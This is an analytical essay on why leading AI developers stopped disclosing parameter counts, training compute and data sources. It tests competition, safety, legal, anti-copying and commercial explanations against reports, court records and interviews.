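The AI Index, a separate yearly statistical survey of the field, looks at the leading models directly. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the developers that no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems. This supports what the companies' own documents show, but it doesn't date the change. "No longer" also fits Anthropic poorly, since it never published a parameter count for Claude.

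The survey also shows how missing figures can distort a trend. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while estimates of training compute have kept rising. Stanford HAI notes that the leading laboratories stopped reporting parameter counts during that time. The reported counts therefore cover only models whose developers still publish their size, and the largest models could have kept growing without appearing in the data.

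OpenAI's disclosure declined suddenly, with most of the drop between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Later losses, such as the name of o3's compute provider, were small because OpenAI had little left to withhold. Google's drop between PaLM and PaLM 2 was just as sudden, but none of these audits measured it. Google's total score in the Transparency Index was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, which is consistent with Google having stopped disclosing the main figures before the Index began. Anthropic had no comparable early period of openness.

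The pattern is uneven among developers of open-weight models. Meta's disclosure fell sharply, partly recovered and then fell again, while DeepSeek has disclosed a little less about pretraining with each recent release. Projects that also release their data and code, such as OLMo, show no general decline, and IBM and Writer disclosed more in 2025 than in 2024.

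## Which explanations fit the record

OpenAI and Google made their largest cuts in disclosure within two months of each other in 2023. Meta and DeepSeek went on publishing compute figures after that, and Anthropic had never published comparable figures. A good explanation of the decline also has to account for these differences. The companies and their critics have offered five explanations: competition, safety, legal exposure over training data, protection against copying, and the change from research group to product company.

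If competition was the cause, developers would have started hiding whatever helps rivals catch up when those rivals threatened their sales, and the leaders would have gone first because they had the most to lose. If safety was the cause, developers would have hidden their methods before their totals, disclosed less as their models became more dangerous, and still shared the facts with people they trusted. If legal risk was the cause, developers would have stopped naming data sources but kept reporting parameter counts, and this would have happened mainly at companies with doubtful rights to their data. Developers trying to prevent copying would have protected what their models write, especially the reasoning, so this motive should matter mostly from 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If developers became secretive because they turned into product companies, each would have stopped disclosing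 most kinds of detail around the time it came to depend on sales, and the companies most dependent on selling models would disclose the least.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Useful details go when rivals threaten sales, first at the leaders | OpenAI and Google cut size and compute within six months of ChatGPT's launch | Anthropic disclosed little even as a newcomer; Meta published its filters but hid its sources |
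| Safety | Methods go before totals; secrecy grows with danger | OpenAI forecast it in 2018; o1's training methods are still secret | OpenAI and Anthropic published more figures in 2026, when their models were most dangerous |
| Legal exposure | Names of data sources go; size and compute stay | Meta's Llama papers; developers using openly available data name their sources | Missing sizes, compute and loss |
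| Copying | Reasoning text goes, from 2024 | Summaries in place of reasoning at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Everything OpenAI withheld in 2023 |
| Product company | Most details go when sales start to matter; sellers disclose least | Google's reported 2023 rule that papers follow products | OpenAI's fullest paper came after it took investors; IBM and Writer sell models and disclose the most |

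Legal exposure and copying are each a good explanation for why companies withhold one kind of information. The other three explanations could all explain the missing model sizes and compute totals, and evidence from inside the companies helps to tell them apart.

### OpenAI's change of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. On March 11, 2019, it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had decided to scale up much faster than planned and would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, which for the first round was 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. TechCrunch began its article that day by suggesting OpenAI "may not be quite so open going forward".

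OpenAI wrote that its day-to-day work was not changing and that it would focus on developing technology rather than commercial products. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. In the post about the deal, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but said that would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI needed such a partner because it lacked an advantage that many corporate laboratories had, which was belonging to companies with large cloud businesses and so not having to pay market rates for computing time.

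This change of form was not enough on its own to make OpenAI secretive. The GPT-3 paper came out ten months after the Microsoft deal and disclosed more than OpenAI had before or has since. The GPT-4 report did not come until four years after the creation of OpenAI LP. The new structure may still have been necessary, because it gave OpenAI investors who expected a return and a plan to earn it by licensing technology. But it did not affect disclosure until OpenAI had a popular product to protect, which it did not have in 2020.

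Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, made the opposite case in court in 2026. His lawyer argued that the $13 billion Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2023 let OpenAI's leaders enrich themselves while failing to open-source their technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that there was no record of any promise to Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Live updates*), but its verdict doesn't explain why OpenAI left a parameter count out of a technical report.

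An email from 2016 is better evidence of what OpenAI's founders intended. On January 2, about three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on whether AI should be open. The article considered a case in which AI improves suddenly and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe system. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in its response to Musk's lawsuit, but ended the quotation before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". VentureBeat reproduced that remark.

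When Sutskever wrote the email, OpenAI had no outside investors, product or serious commercial rival, but the email shows that its leaders already expected to publish less. OpenAI therefore did not invent safety as an excuse in 2023. The email also shows that openness was partly a way to hire researchers, and a company needs openness much less for hiring once it is famous. However, Sutskever was writing about sharing the science in general, years before OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-4's size. When it did decide, he ranked competition above safety as a reason for withholding details.

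### Google's papers and products

Google changed its policy a month before OpenAI published the GPT-4 report. For years Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, had encouraged staff to publish, and they had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a quarterly meeting in February 2023, Dean told them that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported this, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes the article.

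Google had reportedly decided to share less before it could have read the GPT-4 report. ChatGPT, which had come out three months before Dean's meeting, is a more likely trigger, even though the PaLM 2 report, which withheld the model's size in May, looks like an imitation of OpenAI's. In April, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, which Alba and Love (2023) described as its latest move to avoid falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the merger to speed up the company's progress considerably.

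Dean's reported rule of delaying a paper until the product is ready doesn't fully explain the PaLM 2 report, though. Google was already putting PaLM 2 into its products when the report came out, so under that rule it could have published the model's size. Google must have had another reason to withhold it, or have decided that an ordinary product announcement didn't call for such figures.

Fox Business asked both companies for comment for *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, but printed no reply. The article suggested that legal liability for copyrighted training data could be another reason to publish less. Dean discussed the policy later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around the end of 2024. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, said in the same interview that Google now published "a little less". Dean said Google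 might never publish work it considered "super critical". It might put other work into a product first and describe it later, in full or only in outline, as it had often done with techniques for its Pixel phone cameras. He said it still published many other papers.

Dean described a more flexible policy than the rule the Post reported, but he confirmed the main point, that Google weighs the needs of its products before it publishes. Neither Dean nor Shazeer expressed regret about the transformer paper, which gave OpenAI the basis for its GPT models. Shazeer thought it was good that the idea had spread, because he believed AI would create so much wealth that companies were not fighting over a fixed amount.

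In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it even harder to publish. It cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Certain papers had to wait six months and researchers needed several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Gemini compared with models such as GPT-4. One current researcher, quoted in Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper "for general use now".

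DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, which comes close to confirming the motive. The accounts of the exact rules are anonymous, but seven sources and DeepMind's own mention of competition make the general picture convincing. A six-month wait is also not extreme for DeepMind, which published its Gopher paper a year after training the model. Its reported reluctance to publish papers that show Gemini's weaknesses is more of a departure. A rival could not learn how to build anything from such papers, so here the company was protecting a product's reputation.

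Both sets of rules apply to research papers. They show what Google's managers worried about in 2023 and 2025, but nobody has reported a rule about what to put in a model's technical report.

### Developers that kept publishing

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withheld the size of their leading models, while Meta and DeepSeek published enough for readers to work out the cost of theirs, in the Llama 3 paper (July) and the DeepSeek-V3 technical report (December).

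| Item | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion, 37 billion of them active |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Compute by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 |
| Chip-hours | About 26 million, calculated from compute and speed | 2.788 million |
| Cost | None given | $5.576 million, at $2 per chip-hour |
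| Data | Shares by kind of content, no sources | No sources or shares |

Meta reported that each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak. At that speed, 16,384 chips would need about 67 days of uninterrupted work to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $53 million. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware faults. A rival planning a cluster of that size could learn a lot from this record.

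DeepSeek split its total into 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 for post-training. The pretraining figures imply about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which is plausible for an H800. DeepSeek stated that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments, so the $5.576 million covers only the final run.

Both companies published engineering details that rivals could use, but neither named the websites or books it trained on, which would have told rivals little. This again fits legal exposure better than competition. Other companies therefore seem to have had different reasons for dropping size and compute from their reports than for dropping data sources.

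The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released much more with its OLMo models. With the first OLMo in February 2024, it released the parameters, the training and testing code, the training logs and hundreds of copies of the model saved during training. It also released the training data, drawn from Dolma, a collection of about 3 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers, books and other text. Anyone can search this data for a test question, which readers of the GPT-3 paper could not do with that model's data.

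OLMo shows that a developer can publish everything and still produce a useful model, but not that OpenAI could do the same with little risk. Ai2 has no shareholders and doesn't depend on selling access to OLMo. Its models are also much smaller than the leading ones, so their recipes are less valuable to competitors and less dangerous. Ai2's legal risks differ too, since authors seeking damages have more to gain from suing a company with billions in revenue.

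### Whether challengers disclose until they catch up

A company with few customers has reasons to be open. Detailed papers help it recruit researchers who want their own work to be read, a point Sutskever made in 2016. They can also be good advertising. A developer that says it nearly matched the leaders for less than $6 million gains a great deal from publishing that figure. Releasing a model's weights also discloses some details automatically, because anyone who downloads them can count the parameters and see the architecture. The developer can still withhold the data, compute and method.

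But many challengers have not been open. Anthropic withheld its models' sizes from the beginning, when it was much smaller than OpenAI. xAI, which started in 2023, scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Transparency Index, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score. Around the end of 2024, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared seven models from five companies. It found the large technology companies generally more open than the start-ups, according to Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*. The need to attract users and staff may encourage disclosure, but it doesn't guarantee it.

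The evidence that challengers stop disclosing as they catch up is also mixed. DeepSeek fits, because its reports have covered slightly less of pretraining with each recent release. Mistral also fits, since it moved from a downloadable model to a closed one and lost 37 points. But AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its compute without becoming a leader. Meta described its training most fully with Llama 3, when it was closest to the leading models, and wrote much less about Llama 4, which did not close the gap. Google was among the leaders when it published the PaLM report in 2022.

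A company's customers may affect how much it discloses more than its competitive position does. In the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78 points. A bank answers to regulators and may demand documents before it buys a model, while chatbot users rarely ask about training compute. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

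This is a problem for the simplest form of the product-company explanation, because selling a model evidently doesn't require secrecy. Rivals could gain less from IBM's and Writer's figures than from OpenAI's, since nobody needs IBM's recipe to reach the frontier. The product-company explanation works better as part of the competitive one, in which developers became secretive when they had both a valuable product and rivals close enough to copy it. OpenAI had investors but no mass-market product in 2020, and Google had strong models but no comparable product in 2022. After ChatGPT, both had a market to compete for.

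David Robusto, who wrote the policy group's report, gave Tech Brew another reason that has little to do with strategy. Good documentation takes time to write, and companies now update their models so often that it falls behind. This can explain why a minor update gets a less detailed card than the model before it, but not why companies leave out parameter counts, which would take a single line.

### Dangerous recipes and useful measurements

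The safety explanation can be made more strongly than OpenAI made it in 2023. Training a powerful model takes money, computing power and knowledge of what works. A published training method supplies the knowledge and reduces the money and computing power needed, because readers can skip the failed experiments. DeepSeek's R1 paper, for example, listed methods that had not worked. If the model can help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon, publishing the method spreads that ability to people who could not have developed it themselves, and nobody can withdraw the method later.

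The argument became stronger in 2026 because Anthropic revealed how little compute a leading model can need. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US-Chinese agreement on AI, would make research public while limiting who can carry it out. backslashN explains that publishing better algorithms is safe if governments monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. That no longer holds if a smaller, unmonitored group is enough.

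But safety was also the reason OpenAI and Anthropic gave for publishing figures in 2026. Pachocki wrote that the decision to release OpenAI's loss curve "took some consideration". Anthropic said it published its compute figures because the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development. It also plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve as part of an effort to prevent AI systems from repeatedly improving themselves without human oversight.

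Both companies could also benefit from these disclosures. A steep curve makes a company look good, and a company that wants its rivals to accept limits has to offer something first. But Don't Worry About the Vase thanked OpenAI for publishing its curve "at a real cost to itself", and a disclosure is better evidence of a sincere motive when it hurts the company making it. OpenAI's curve also put pressure on others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, responded that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's silence in 2023 had given Google less reason to publish, whereas its disclosure in 2026 gave rivals more reason to.

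The case for secrecy and the case for openness can both be right because they mostly concern different information. Training algorithms, reward rules and methods for making data show others how to build a model. Measurements such as loss curves and compute totals don't, but they show how fast a developer is advancing and help outsiders judge whether it is keeping a promise to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic released only measurements in 2026. Safety is therefore a good reason to hide the method behind o1, a poor reason to hide GPT-4's parameter count, and hardly a reason at all to hide which websites a company crawled.

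The boundary is not exact, because even a compute total can help another developer decide what to attempt, and some safety questions can't be answered without parts of the recipe. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this limited METR's work on a report about the risk of losing control of AI. The companies expected every question to have an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. It could ask whether their models reason in a form other than readable language, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use such architectures. For months, until the companies had decided what to redact, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers.

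Cotra would prefer Plan A, under which anyone could see the code, designs and experiments that AI researchers see, but not the model's parameters. Scientists could then find problems they hadn't known to ask about, and researchers at rival companies could spot violations. She concedes that this would eliminate extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects that a more limited system of outside auditors will have to suffice. Auditors could read a training recipe without publishing it, which would answer most of the safety argument for secrecy. OpenAI's safety reason for withholding GPT-4's details would have been easier to believe if the company had named the third parties it promised to inform.

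### Motives on record

The table separates steps for which someone involved has given or revealed a reason from those where outsiders can only compare dates.

| Step | Evidence of motive | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's details (March 2023) | OpenAI's stated reasons and Sutskever's ranking | Competition first, then safety |
| Google withholds PaLM 2's size (May 2023) | Dean's reported rule on papers; nothing about this report | Competition, by inference |
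| Meta drops its table of sources (July 2023) | Timing only | Legal exposure, by inference |
| Meta hides a source of books for Llama 3 (2024) | Internal email that came out in court | Legal exposure |
| OpenAI hides o1's reasoning (September 2024) | The announcement and a later comment by its product chief | Copying, along with monitoring and user experience |
| DeepMind delays papers (2025) | Scientists' accounts and the company's reply | Competition |
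| Anthropic and Google replace reasoning with summaries (2025) | Mainly timing | Copying, by inference |
| OpenAI and Anthropic publish loss curves (2026) | Signed articles by their chief scientists | Safety, as a reason to disclose |

Meta's email is the most reliable of these documents because its author was writing for colleagues and had no reason to make the decision look good. Sutskever's ranking is also fairly strong evidence because it didn't make OpenAI look good. OpenAI's written reasons for hiding o1's reasoning are weaker evidence of how much each reason mattered, because the company chose which ones to explain at length.

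Anthropic is harder to assess because it never changed its policy on parameter counts, so there is no date to compare with other events. Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. That applies to Anthropic too, but he was describing a general practice. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, and it sells its models in the same market as OpenAI. Either safety or competition would have been enough reason to keep the figures secret from the start.

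Several causes also overlap in the most important step, OpenAI's decision to withhold details of GPT-4's training. Competition and the shift to products both became urgent after ChatGPT, so the dates can't show which mattered more. Withholding details to slow down rivals could serve either competition or safety, and legal risk was another possible reason to withhold details of the training data. Internal messages about the drafting of the report, like those that revealed Meta's reasoning, could make it possible to tell these motives apart.
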